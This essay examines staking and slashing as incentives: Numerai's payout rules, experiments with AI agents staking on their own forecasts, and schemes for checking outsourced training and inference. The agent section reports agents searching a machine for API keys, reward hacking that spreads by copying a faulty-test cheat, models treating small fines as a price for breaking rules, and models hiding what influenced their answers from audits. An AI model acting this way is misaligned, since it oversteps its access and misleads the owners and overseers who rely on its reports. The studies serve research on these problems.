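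Numerai later replaced the auction with payouts proportional to the stake. In the version Craib described, a model whose predictions had a 1% correlation with the results gained 1% of its stake, and one with a −1% correlation lost 1%. The formula has since become more complicated, and Numerai changed it three times in 2026. It raised the weights on its two scores on 1 January, moved to scores measured over 60 trading days on 28 August, and changed the scores themselves on 6 November (Numerai, 2026).

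Under the rules in Numerai's *Staking*, a model's return on its stake in a round is now

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC,

with gains capped at 200% of the stake and losses at 100%.

For both scores, Numerai first "neutralizes" the predictions by subtracting the part that a list of known exposures can explain. If a model simply favours large technology companies, for example, its predictions will seem accurate whenever those companies do well, although the fund could have made the same bet without it. NCORR, or neutral correlation, is the correlation between the neutralized predictions and how the stocks turn out, which Numerai measures over 60 trading days after a lag of two.

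NMMC, or neutral Meta Model contribution, measures what the model adds to the forecast the fund already has. Numerai's *Definitions* gives the method for contribution scores. If v is the model's predictions and u is the Meta Model's, Numerai first calculates

v − u × (u·v)/(u·u),

which removes whatever the two have in common, and then takes the covariance of the remainder with the results. A perfect copy of the Meta Model would have nothing left and score zero.

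Suppose a modeller stakes 10 NMR, and his model gets an NCORR of 0.02 and an NMMC of 0.003. His return is 0.16 + 0.096, or 25.6%, so he gets back 12.56 NMR. If the scores are instead −0.01 and −0.004, his return is −0.08 − 0.128, or −20.8%, so he gets back 7.92 NMR and Numerai burns the other 2.08.

A model whose predictions are right on balance can also lose money. With an NCORR of 0.01 and an NMMC of −0.004, the return is −4.8%, because the part of the model's predictions that differed from the Meta Model's was wrong.

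Each round takes about 12 weeks to settle, and nobody can withdraw a stake before then. New rounds open five times a week, and about 64 are running at once, so a modeller who wants 64 NMR staked in total puts 1 NMR on each. Modellers can also enter without a stake, and Numerai scores those predictions the same way but gives them zero weight in the Meta Model.

Numerai burns the stakes modellers lose, and argues that there is therefore no "house" that profits when a modeller loses. This is nearly right, but the company holds NMR itself, in wallets listed in its *NMR token data*, so it shares in whatever other holders gain from a burn. The burn may also come late or not at all, because if a modeller automatically stakes again on the same model, Numerai carries the loss forward and subtracts it from the model's later gains.

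A further rule, the churn penalty, reduces the payouts of models whose predictions change too much from one round to the next, since the fund can't trade on them profitably. Churn, x, is the average change in the neutralized predictions compared with up to five recent rounds. The modeller keeps this share of any gain:

min(1, 2/(1 + exp(10 × (x − 0.1)))).

Churn of up to 0.1 does not reduce a modeller's gain. At 0.2 the modeller keeps about 54% of the gain, and at 0.5, which Numerai (2026) considers effectively untradeable, the modeller keeps less than 4%. Churn does not change losses.

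A new model is treated as having a churn of 1, so in its first round it keeps about 0.025% of any gain while risking its whole stake. This makes entering a fresh model every round in the hope of a lucky start pointless. The rule resembles the poor treatment of newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model, but it applies only until the new model has an earlier submission to compare with.

Some of this may not be in force. Numerai's *Scoring* confirms that the first round under the new formula opened on 6 November 2026. Numerai scheduled the churn penalty for rounds from 14 November, but its documentation still described the penalty as planned in early December. Rounds take about 12 weeks, so the first results under the new formula will not be final until around the end of January 2027.

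### Burning the stakes of honest people

A careful Ethereum validator can avoid slashing, but even careful modellers sometimes mispredict the stock market. Suppose a good model returns 10% a round on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. If its results follow a bell curve, it loses part of its stake in about 31% of rounds, compared with 50% for a model that guesses. If its owner could judge it only by separate 60-day periods, about four a year, the average return would take about four years to be two standard errors above zero.

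In the terms used earlier for sizing a stake, the chance of slashing an honest contributor, f, is not far below the chance of slashing a bad one, d. If Numerai paid a fixed fee for each entry, it would therefore need very large stakes to deter guessing. But the payout depends on the stake and the score, so as long as the caps don't matter, a random prediction has an expected return of about zero whether the stake is 0.1 NMR, the minimum, or 1,000. The guesser loses what he could have earned on the money elsewhere. Numerai therefore doesn't have to calculate how large a stake must be to make guessing unprofitable. Splitting a stake across thousands of random models doesn't help the guesser either, because payouts are proportional to the stake.

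### Staking on two opposite predictions

The caps on gains and losses create an exception to this. They were symmetric before November 2026, but a stake can now triple, while the most it can lose is its full value. Like other convex payouts, this can make it profitable to split a stake between opposite bets.

Suppose a modeller enters one model and a second that reverses all of the first's predictions, and stakes 1 NMR on each. If the first has a weighted score of +1.5, the second has −1.5. The first gains 1.5 NMR. The second would lose 1.5 NMR, but it can lose only the 1 NMR staked on it, so the pair gains 0.5 NMR. If the winning model's score is x, the pair gains nothing when x is below 1, x − 1 NMR when x is between 1 and 2, and 1 NMR when x is above 2. The pair never loses, provided that churn is low enough to avoid the penalty. It also gives the fund nothing, because equally staked opposite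 predictions cancel out in the Meta Model.

This is a derivation from the published formula, not a reported abuse. Whether it would be profitable depends on how often scores go beyond ±1, which takes roughly an NCORR of 0.05 and an NMMC of 0.02. Typical scores are much smaller. Numerai's *ALLOY52_HIT_E971AB8*, the page of one live model, shows an average contribution of 0.0004 over the past year on the older version of the score, and a rank of 4,396th. At the new weight of 32, that contribution would be worth about 1.3% of a stake. Numerai's *ALLOY52_HIT_92AC60E*, for another model from the same account, shows a rank of 11,815th and a contribution of −0.0019, which would be a loss of about 6% at the same weight. But single rounds vary far more than yearly averages.

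Numerai reports that under its previous system, gains and losses in the main tournament reached at most 1–2% a round and almost never hit the cap, which was then 5%. These figures are only partly reassuring, because the weights on the two scores have since risen more than tenfold and the scores themselves have changed.

Comparing the trick's earnings with the cost of capital shows roughly when it would be worthwhile. If money can earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up 2 NMR for 12 weeks costs about 0.046 NMR. If weighted scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, they fall outside ±1 in about one round in 22, and the pair earns 0.0085 NMR on average, well below that cost. The pair breaks even only when the standard deviation is about 0.7, which would mean that stakes routinely gained or lost more than half their value in a round. Neutralizing makes extreme scores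 harder to engineer because it removes the simplest way of getting them, betting everything on one sector or style of stock. Numerai could close the loophole entirely by making the caps equal again.

### Stakes as a measure of confidence

Stakes also determine how much each modeller influences the fund's forecast. The Meta Model is a stake-weighted average, so a modeller with 1% of the total stake supplies 1% of the forecast. In the old auction, modellers submitted c as well as s, but under the present rules they can express confidence only through the amount they stake.

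The amount people stake depends on more than their confidence. An engineer who stakes 1% of her $1 million has ten times the weight of a student who stakes half of his $2,000, although the student is evidently more confident. Someone who trusts his model but expects the price of NMR to fall may stake very little. Numerai lets people stake only on their own submissions, so that a stake shows belief in one's own work, but it also mentions an independent marketplace where modellers sell predictions to each other. A buyer who submits these predictions as his own can stake on work he may not understand.

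Payouts improve the measure over time, because successful modellers end up with more to stake, while the stakes on unsuccessful models shrink. Numerai calculates that a model earning a steady 10% a round returns about 47% over 260 rounds, or roughly a year, if its owner restakes the winnings. The weights therefore come to reflect past results as well as confidence, and nobody at the fund has to decide whom to trust.

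This makes it harder to tell whether modellers' confidence is informative. Craib said that the models with the most stake tend to perform best. But if good results make stakes grow, the largest stakes will belong to models with good past results even if modellers can't judge their own models. A better test would be to compare models whose modellers have just added new money with others that have the same record, and see which perform better afterwards.

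### Evidence from the fund

Almost all the public evidence about how well the method works comes from Numerai, which has a financial interest in its success. In a company statement carried by Markets Media's *JPMorgan Secures $500m Capacity in Numerai* (2025), Numerai reported that its fund returned 25.45% net in 2024, with only one losing month. It also reported a very high Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with how much they vary, of 2.75. Numerai called 2024 its best year and mentioned unspecified "challenges" along the way.

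Numerai (2025) repeated the 2024 figure when it raised $30 million in November 2025. Neither announcement gives returns for 2023 or any other year besides 2024, and the company states in its FAQ that it does not disclose the fund's performance. A fund that publishes only its best year presents investors with much the same problem as a modeller who submits only his best backtest.

Numerai managed about $60 million in 2022 and $450 million by August 2025. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports more than $900 million by December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier. Numerai plans to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. JPMorgan's asset management arm, which has secured the right to invest up to $500 million, presumably saw return figures that the public hasn't. But assets also grow when investors add money, so this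 growth is weak evidence of strong returns, and Hedgeweek's article gives no returns for 2025 or 2026.

Even a full set of the fund's returns would be weak evidence about staking, because returns also depend on the data the fund buys, how it turns forecasts into trades, how it limits risk and what it pays to trade.

Two of Numerai's claims are more relevant. Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026) states that the Meta Model continues to outperform any single internal model, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, but it would probably be true without stakes, since the errors in thousands of varied forecasts partly cancel out and their average often beats any one of them. Craib also said that Numerai had tried alternatives to simple stake weighting, and that they were always a little worse and a little less robust. This is the right comparison, but he didn't say what the alternatives were or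 how large the difference was.

The evidence lacks an independent comparison of the stake-weighted average with an equal-weighted average, and with one weighted by past scores alone, on the same live predictions over several years. If stake weighting beat equal weighting but not past scores, the stakes would be keeping out noise without revealing anything more about confidence. The comparison should also include unstaked models. Numerai could supply the data because it already scores them the same way as staked ones, but people who decline to stake may differ in other ways from those who do.

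Until someone does this, the strongest evidence for staking is Craib's story about the thousands of random accounts. The story comes only from the founder, but it fits the arithmetic, because requiring a stake lowers the expected profit of a random entry from a positive amount to about zero.

### Why markets suit the method

Stock market results arrive on a schedule, so contributors know when they enter a round that it will settle in about 12 weeks. Numerai can hold the stake until then and return what is left. Because it scores every prediction, it doesn't need to detect bad work before the contributor leaves. But a move from 20 to 60 trading days, which gave modellers a longer horizon, also locked up their money for another eight weeks.

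The result is also numerical, so payouts can rise and fall smoothly with accuracy, and nobody has to decide whether a model was good enough. A small error in the score changes the payout only slightly. Modellers still depend on Numerai to choose the target and calculate the scores, but the scoring code is public.

A modeller also has little power over the result. Someone who stakes on a vote may be able to bribe voters, but a person with a few hundred dollars in NMR can't move the world's stock markets. The exception is a modeller with enough stake to influence the fund. Now that modellers can see which companies the data describe, such a person could buy shares in one, predict that it will do well, and hope that the fund's purchases push up the price. Craib said that the fund trades only the most liquid stocks, which limits its effect on prices, and any one modeller's share of the forecast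 is usually small. But any profit on the shares would come from outside the tournament, so the tournament's caps and penalties wouldn't apply to it.

The files are also fairly harmless, because a list of numbers can't contain hidden dangerous behaviour the way a contributed model can. The numbers can only be wrong, and the file's weight limits their effect on the fund. Numerai therefore gets most of what it needs by paying for honest predictions.

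Craib doubted that crowdsourced models would work as well in other fields. In finance, being right 52% of the time instead of 51% makes a huge difference. He thought the approach suited tasks such as detecting cancer in medical images much less. He was more optimistic about staking itself, because almost any company could use a way to impose a loss on bad actors online.

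## What AI agents do when they stake on their own work

Numerai and similar projects now receive work from AI agents, language models that write and run code, use other software and act with little supervision. Staking is supposed to work because contributors know how well they tested their work and don't want to lose money. An agent may be wrong about how well it tested its work, and the money it stakes usually belongs to somebody else.

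### Virtual stakes on disguised market data

In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) tested 128 agents on Everesteer, a prediction platform they built and operate. The data describe futures contracts, with names and dates hidden so a language model can't use what it has read about past crises. Each agent received one prompt and trained models to predict how the contracts would rank over about 20 trading days. It then worked through four rounds, each covering roughly a year of unseen data.

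Before each round, the agent divides a virtual balance, initially $10, among its models. Each model earns its stake multiplied by its score, which lies between −1 and 1 and rewards both accuracy and originality. A $10 stake on a model that scores 0.05 earns 50 cents.

| Experiments | Model | Agents | Mean return | Never staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 | 20.2% | 0 |
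| | Kimi K3 | 16 | 11.1% | 2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 2.2% | 8 |
| Fifth | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 10.1% | 2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 8.9% | 0 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 7.3% | 0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 0.0% | 8 |

The fifth experiment used slightly different scoring, so its returns can be compared only with each other. No agent beat the platform's benchmark model, which returned 28.2% in the earlier experiments and 26.7% in the fifth. The groups are small, and Bencsik and colleagues chose their analyses after seeing the results. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, the gap between Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol remains statistically significant, but the gap between Opus and Kimi does not.

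On Numerai, a modeller who doesn't stake may doubt his model. On Everesteer, the prompts told agents to stake in every round, so the 20 that never staked had failed to carry out the task. In one experiment, eight agents ended their turn while still building models and nothing restarted them, so a project would be wrong to interpret their missing stakes as doubt.

The stakes that agents did place were also weak evidence of their confidence. Agents free to choose staked an average of 85% of their balance in the first round and 99% afterwards. An agent that maximises its expected balance should stake everything whenever it expects a positive score, because its expected gain is proportional to its stake. It therefore stakes as much when it expects a score of 0.01 as when it expects 0.2. Compared with staking everything in equal parts, the Opus agents' own choices raised their return by 0.3 percentage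 points, and the Kimi agents' choices lowered theirs by 2.2.

Some agents were wrong even about whether their score would be positive. Before the rounds began, agents could test models on a practice year in which the patterns in the training data were reversed. Eight agents then inverted their predictions and staked on them, five despite positive results from their own tests. Agents lost 24 of 25 stakes on inverted predictions, compared with 16 of 714 other stakes. But all the agents faced the same four years, which happened to follow the older pattern. If the market had really changed, the inverted predictions might have won.

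In separate runs without stakes, agents reported how well their models had predicted data held back from training. Typical true correlations were around 0.11, but 39 of 162 reports overstated the result by more than 0.2. Most of these errors came from an unintentional mistake in testing. Agents that held back random days were testing on days whose 20-day outcomes overlapped with those in the training data, and in 26 of 28 such runs they overstated the result by more than 0.2. In most of the 115 runs that held back later periods, agents reported results close to their eventual scores. A stake can't reveal knowledge the contributor doesn't have, and an agent that relies on an inflated test result may stake heavily on a poor model.

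Bencsik and colleagues also read the transcripts of 91 agents that people ran at hackathons and in the platform's live tournament. In one New York round, all five agents that staked on inverted models lost between 10% and 34%, while the six that didn't invert theirs gained between 12% and 22%. The transcripts also contain eight conduct incidents. Some agents searched the machine for API keys, which are passwords for software services, and guessed a missing character in one. Others refused to copy participants' models. Everesteer's payouts depend only on predictions, so an agent could search for passwords without risking its stake.

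### Bets that rise with confidence

Stakes were more informative in a small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025). Six language models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers would be right. In half the runs, each predictor started with a million units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds.

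Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. With only nine runs on each side, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = .089). The betting prompt also told the model that it was an expert gambler, so even a real improvement might not come from the stakes. The relation between stake and accuracy was much stronger:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
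| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The payout rule doesn't explain this pattern. If a predictor thinks its prediction has a probability p of being right and stakes s, its expected gain is

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

Whenever p exceeds one half, every extra coin staked raises the expected gain, so a predictor that sought only to maximise its wealth would stake the maximum. In the first round, its balance would cover only about ten maximum bets across 150 predictions, so it would place those on its surest predictions and stake one coin on each of the rest. With the average balances in the study, it could have made about 94 maximum bets per run, or nearly 850 over the nine runs. The real predictors made only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more.

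The models may have been averse to losses, or they may have picked up from human writing the habit of betting more when surer. If it is a habit, training a model to win as many coins as possible could remove it, and stake size would no longer indicate confidence. A project could instead reward stakes that rise with confidence by charging a fee of s²/200,000 coins on a bet of s coins. The best stake for a model with probability p of being right would then be 100,000 × (2p − 1) coins, which is 48,000 at 74% confidence and 98,000 at 99%.

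Part of the pattern may also come from timing. Average balances grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million before the last round, while accuracy rose from 75% to 87% as predictors learned which models were weak. Later bets could therefore be larger and more accurate even if the stakes within each round were random. Timing can't account for all of the 99%, since average accuracy never exceeded 87% in any round.

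### Many agents built on one model

A stake-weighted average works best when contributors make different mistakes. On Everesteer, the daily results of Opus agents with the same prompt had average correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. If N equally good forecasters make errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For eight agents with a correlation of 0.81, this is about 1.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.23 here.

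*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with a different task and an older, smaller model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Agents kept their winnings, so those that had been right gained influence, much as successful modellers do on Numerai. But the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%, and using 40 agents didn't help.

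They traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were built around common misconceptions, which may have inflated these figures. Using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones.

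Stake weighting can make this problem worse. Suppose nine equally accurate agents stake the same amount. Eight share a model and have errors with a correlation of 0.81, while the ninth is independent. The eight receive 89% of the weight, and the combined forecast has an average squared error about 67% as large as a single agent's. If the eight together received only 55%, the error would fall to about 45%. This need not involve a Sybil attack, since eight strangers may simply have chosen the same model. (Shared models also distort payments to evaluators for agreeing with each other.)

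Paying for originality helps if the project measures it against the other contributors' work. Numerai's contribution score does this, so near-copies earn less as the combined forecast incorporates them. Everesteer measures originality against a fixed benchmark and a fixed set of core features, so it can pay each of eight similar agents for the same idea.

### Whether agents respond to penalties

In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

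Marking the cheat as rejected did little to deter agents, most of which still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Some may have cheated without imitating what they saw, since 33% of agents in an earlier experiment cheated before seeing any teammate's work, after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

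The closest these experiments came to slashing was a line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate "was penalized". This line cut copying from 96% to 68%. The agents had no money at risk, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to losing a stake. It does suggest that publicising penalties can be dangerous, because the record that showed the punishment also showed other agents code that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. When the record contained one cheater whose work was not marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A project could therefore announce that it has slashed someone and explain the rule without publishing the offending work.

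Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating spreads between coding agents. Vaid notes that in that study an earlier Claude model copied far more often than an OpenAI one, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold in other settings.

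Telling an agent about a penalty can make it less obedient. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), models chose office suppliers under a rule requiring certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt mentioned no fine, but only 34% of the time when it mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. A large, likely fine restored compliance to 100%. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 25 trials. The model seems to have treated the small fine as a price for breaking the rule. If small stakes have the same effect, a stake too small to deter cheating may be worse than none.

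A penalty also does not necessarily change an agent's behaviour. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated sellers that invented product features and then lost reputation and sales. The losses alone barely reduced the inventions, which fell sharply only when the software added a note after each loss prompting the seller to reconsider what might have caused it. Without a lasting memory of the note, sellers began inventing features again once their reputation recovered. When a version of the note appeared every round, even sellers that faced no penalty became more honest, so the wording may have accounted for part of the effect.

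By contrast, agents can follow incentives closely when someone spells out the payoffs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to report which parts of a question had influenced their answers. If audits targeted the parts a model had named, it did better by naming none. When the payoffs were explicit, models switched almost completely between hiding these influences and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed. A project that wants a stake to influence an agent directly should therefore state the consequences in the agent's prompt, though this will encourage some models to make the calculation that Okamoto and colleagues observed.

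### Whose loss matters

Slashing a stake reduces the owner's wealth. It affects the agent only if the loss appears in text the agent reads, or if someone trains the model on the result. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that it is unclear how anyone could impose financial penalties on the agents themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will eventually have to give agents incentives of their own, because owners can't supervise every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. That would require identifying agents with stable goals, which is harder than finding the account that holds a stake.

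For now, the owner's loss matters more than the agent's, because an owner who loses money can switch to another model, rewrite the prompt or check the work before submitting it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that can cheat and return under a new identity, and describes the familiar trade-off between deterring cheats and sparing honest contributors. If the owner chooses to cheat, the stake needed to deter it depends on what the owner would gain, as it does for a human contributor.

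When an agent does something its owner neither ordered nor profits from, such as searching a machine for passwords, the owner has no gain to weigh against losing the stake. The stake can at most make the owner supervise the agent more carefully, and only if the project can detect the conduct and has a rule that penalises it.

None of these experiments required owners to stake anything, so they don't show how much more carefully owners would supervise with their own stake at risk. A direct test would offer all owners the same agents and tasks, require real stakes from only half of the owners, and compare how the two groups choose, instruct and check their agents.

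## Checking training and inference done by unknown machines

Some AI work is easier to judge than a prediction or an agent's conduct, because anyone who repeats it should get the same result. Suppose a client pays a stranger to run a particular model on a batch of questions (inference) or to carry out 10,000 steps of training. The stranger can save money by running a smaller model, or by stopping early and returning something plausible. The client could catch this by repeating the job, but a client with the computing power to do that would not have needed to hire anyone.

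A provider can attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program. However, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Proving a single training step of a fairly small model, with 125 million parameters, takes about 15 minutes. Staking schemes avoid this work by letting an answer stand unless somebody disputes it, and by making disputes easy to settle.

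### A dispute about one step

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed such a scheme for Ethereum, called Truebit. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that change if the data behind them change at all. A dispute proceeds as follows:

1. A provider posts a result and a stake.
2. During a challenge window, anyone else can put up a stake and dispute the result. If nobody does, the system accepts it and pays the provider.
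3. If somebody does, the provider publishes hashes of the computation's state at, say, 100 evenly spaced points. The challenger names the first hash that differs from her own, so the fault must lie just before that point.
4. The two repeat this on the disputed stretch until only one step is left.
5. Ethereum's computers run that step and see who was right.
6. The system slashes the loser.

A computation of t steps takes log t / log c rounds with c points per round. For example, a trillion steps with 100 points per round takes six rounds.

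At most half of a losing provider's stake goes to the challengers, so he can't recover all of it by challenging himself from a second account. A losing challenger also forfeits her stake, which discourages frivolous disputes. Whoever misses a deadline loses automatically, even if the answer was right.

### Chips that round differently

Verde, from the company Gensyn, adapts this game to machine learning. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and compares their results. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, first looks for the training step where they diverged. The providers save checkpoints as they train, then rerun the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints until the dispute narrows to a single step. With 20 checkpoints in each run, each provider repeats less than 6% of the training. Storing the checkpoints takes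 a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The referee then examines the many operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first one on which they differ. If they disagree about which operation belongs there or what its inputs were, the referee resolves the dispute using the client's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

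Comparing a provider's result with a referee's works only if honest machines get identical results, and different chips often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips split sums among their processors in different ways, so an honest provider could lose its stake because its chip differs from the referee's.

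Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a software library that makes every chip add up the terms of each entry in a matrix product in the same order, while still calculating separate entries in parallel. Training a model with a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Two providers using A100s would together need about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run, far less than a cryptographic proof would require. But RepOps keeps results identical only for jobs that run on a single chip, at a higher numerical precision than many large models use, and developers train large models on many chips at once.

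Verde accepts the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them lie in different ways, it exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude or share a fault, for example because they rent machines from the same data centre. They leave stakes and payments to future work, so Verde can show who was wrong but doesn't give anyone a reason to check.

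### Why checkers stop checking

Suppose a check costs $10 and finding a fault earns $1,000 from the slashed stake. Checking then pays only if more than one job in 100 is bad. If the threat of slashing pushes the rate of bad jobs below that, checkers lose money and stop, and cheating becomes safe again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. A larger reward lowers the break-even rate, but never to zero. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015. The computers that maintain the ledger race to add the next block, and those that skip checking get a head start.

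A checker paid a flat fee can collect it without checking and report that everything is fine, so Truebit plants errors. In about one job in 1,000, the provider must submit a wrong answer on purpose, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot. The provider first commits to hashes of a right and a wrong answer. A random number from the next block, combined with a secret that only the provider knows, then determines which answer the provider must submit. After the challenge window, the provider reveals the secret to show that they followed the rule.

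If a check costs $10, the jackpot has to be at least $10,000. When k accounts report the same planted error, each gets the jackpot divided by 2^(k − 1), so nobody gains by reporting it from several accounts. With a $10,000 jackpot, one account gets $10,000, two get $5,000 each, and three get $2,500 each.

An attacker can exploit this rule by reporting a planted error from 100 accounts, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. After this happens a few times, honest checkers may leave, and the attacker can then submit a false result. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers choose jobs at random and decide whether to stay by counting how many others are active, so that an attacker can't steer them away from a particular job.

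Planted errors are also expensive. Clients fund the jackpots through a tax that Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the job's cost, so $10 of computing would cost between $60 and $510. They also concede that no penalty can deter every attacker, because penalties have to be set without knowing what a false result is worth to someone outside the system.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) instead proposes paying the checkers to do the job as well. The system draws at least two staked providers at random for each job, pays them all, and starts a dispute if their answers differ. An attacker with a sixth of the accounts has at most a 1 in 36 chance of controlling both providers on a job. If the client pays for three providers, the chance of controlling all three is less than 1 in 200.

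Providers might save effort by copying each other, so each must hash snapshots of the computation together with a personal secret. A provider who lets someone else do his work has to give that person either the secret or a large amount of data, and anyone who learns the secret in time can use it to get him slashed and collect half his stake. This doesn't deter people who trust each other. Koch and Reitwießner admit that a pool whose members all copy its administrator could still submit a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

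### Checking a few stages of a long job

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) combines random sampling with a milder version of planted errors. It divides a training job into stages, and a checker retrains a few chosen at random. Before each stage, the provider secretly picks a flag, usually 0 but sometimes 1 or 2, that changes the random numbers used in training. The checker must find which flag reproduces the provider's result, and earns extra for finding a 1 or a 2. A checker who always reports 0 without doing the work will eventually be wrong and pay a penalty.

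The flags give checkers a reason to work without requiring anyone to submit a wrong answer, but they make each check less reliable. The checker tries 0 first and then guesses between 1 and 2. If the guess fails, he assumes the other flag was right. A provider who skips a stage and claims a 1 or a 2 therefore escapes detection half the time.

Let α be the number of stages checked and γ the penalty as a fraction of the pay for the job. If α is at least 2 and honest work is profitable, Cao and colleagues prove that honest training of every stage pays best when

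γ ≥ 1/(2^α − 1).

| Stages checked | Penalty needed, as a share of the pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The number of stages does not appear in the condition, so five checks are enough whether the job has 100 stages or 10,000. The penalty can be small because a provider caught skipping any stage loses the pay for the whole job. If he skips 1% of the stages and the checker samples ten, he has a 4.9% chance of losing all that pay to save 1% of the work.

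The proof covers providers who cheat to save effort, but a saboteur may need to corrupt only one stage. If the job has 1,000 stages and the checker samples ten, the chance of catching him is about 0.5%. By the deterrence condition for sizing a stake, deterring him from accepting $1,000 for the sabotage would require a stake of roughly $200,000, even without any false slashing. The model also assumes that honest work always passes. Cao and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with 1,000 participants and made-up workloads, without training a real model.

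### Fingerprints that tolerate small differences

Inference can be checked with less computation. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while it generates text. The method comes from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers around the world. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (pieces of words), or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. Unlike an ordinary hash, it tolerates the small numerical differences between chips, so honest providers don't need a library like RepOps. In tests, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and never flagged an honest provider. This is strong evidence for the substitutions tested, but the method may miss a provider who learns to keep changes within the differences it tolerates.

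Prime Intellect used this method for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model trained partly on answers generated on strangers' machines. The checker can verify the work up to 100 times faster than the provider can produce it, so checking every batch would add as little as 1% to the computing time. Sampling reduces this further, and if the checker samples one batch in ten, a provider who cheats on 20 batches still has an 88% chance of being caught.

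Checks that take little compute largely remove the verifier's dilemma, because a project can run them itself. It is less clear what happens to a contributor caught cheating. *INTELLECT-2* mentions rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones, but a penalty could mean withheld pay or exclusion, so this isn't evidence that anyone lost a stake. Exclusion alone would do little if contributors can create new keys for free.

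### Scoring the effect on a shared model

Projects that train one model together can check each contribution by measuring its effect on the model, without repeating the work. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system that the Templar project runs on Bittensor. Each contributor trains a copy of the model and submits the resulting changes to its parameters. An evaluator measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on a small sample of text before and after applying the changes, and pays more for larger improvements. Simple checks first exclude contributors who are offline or using an outdated copy, and a running rating reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky samples. Templar used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, with no control over who joined or what hardware they had, and paid contributors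 in tokens with real value.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) uses Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion parameters. Contributors could earn money by copying each other's changes, so each must train on assigned data. The evaluator measures how much a contributor's changes lower the loss on that data and on other data. Honest training should lower it more on the assigned data, for example by 0.03 compared with 0.02 elsewhere. If the figures are reversed, the contributor receives a negative score, because they probably trained on something else or copied the changes.

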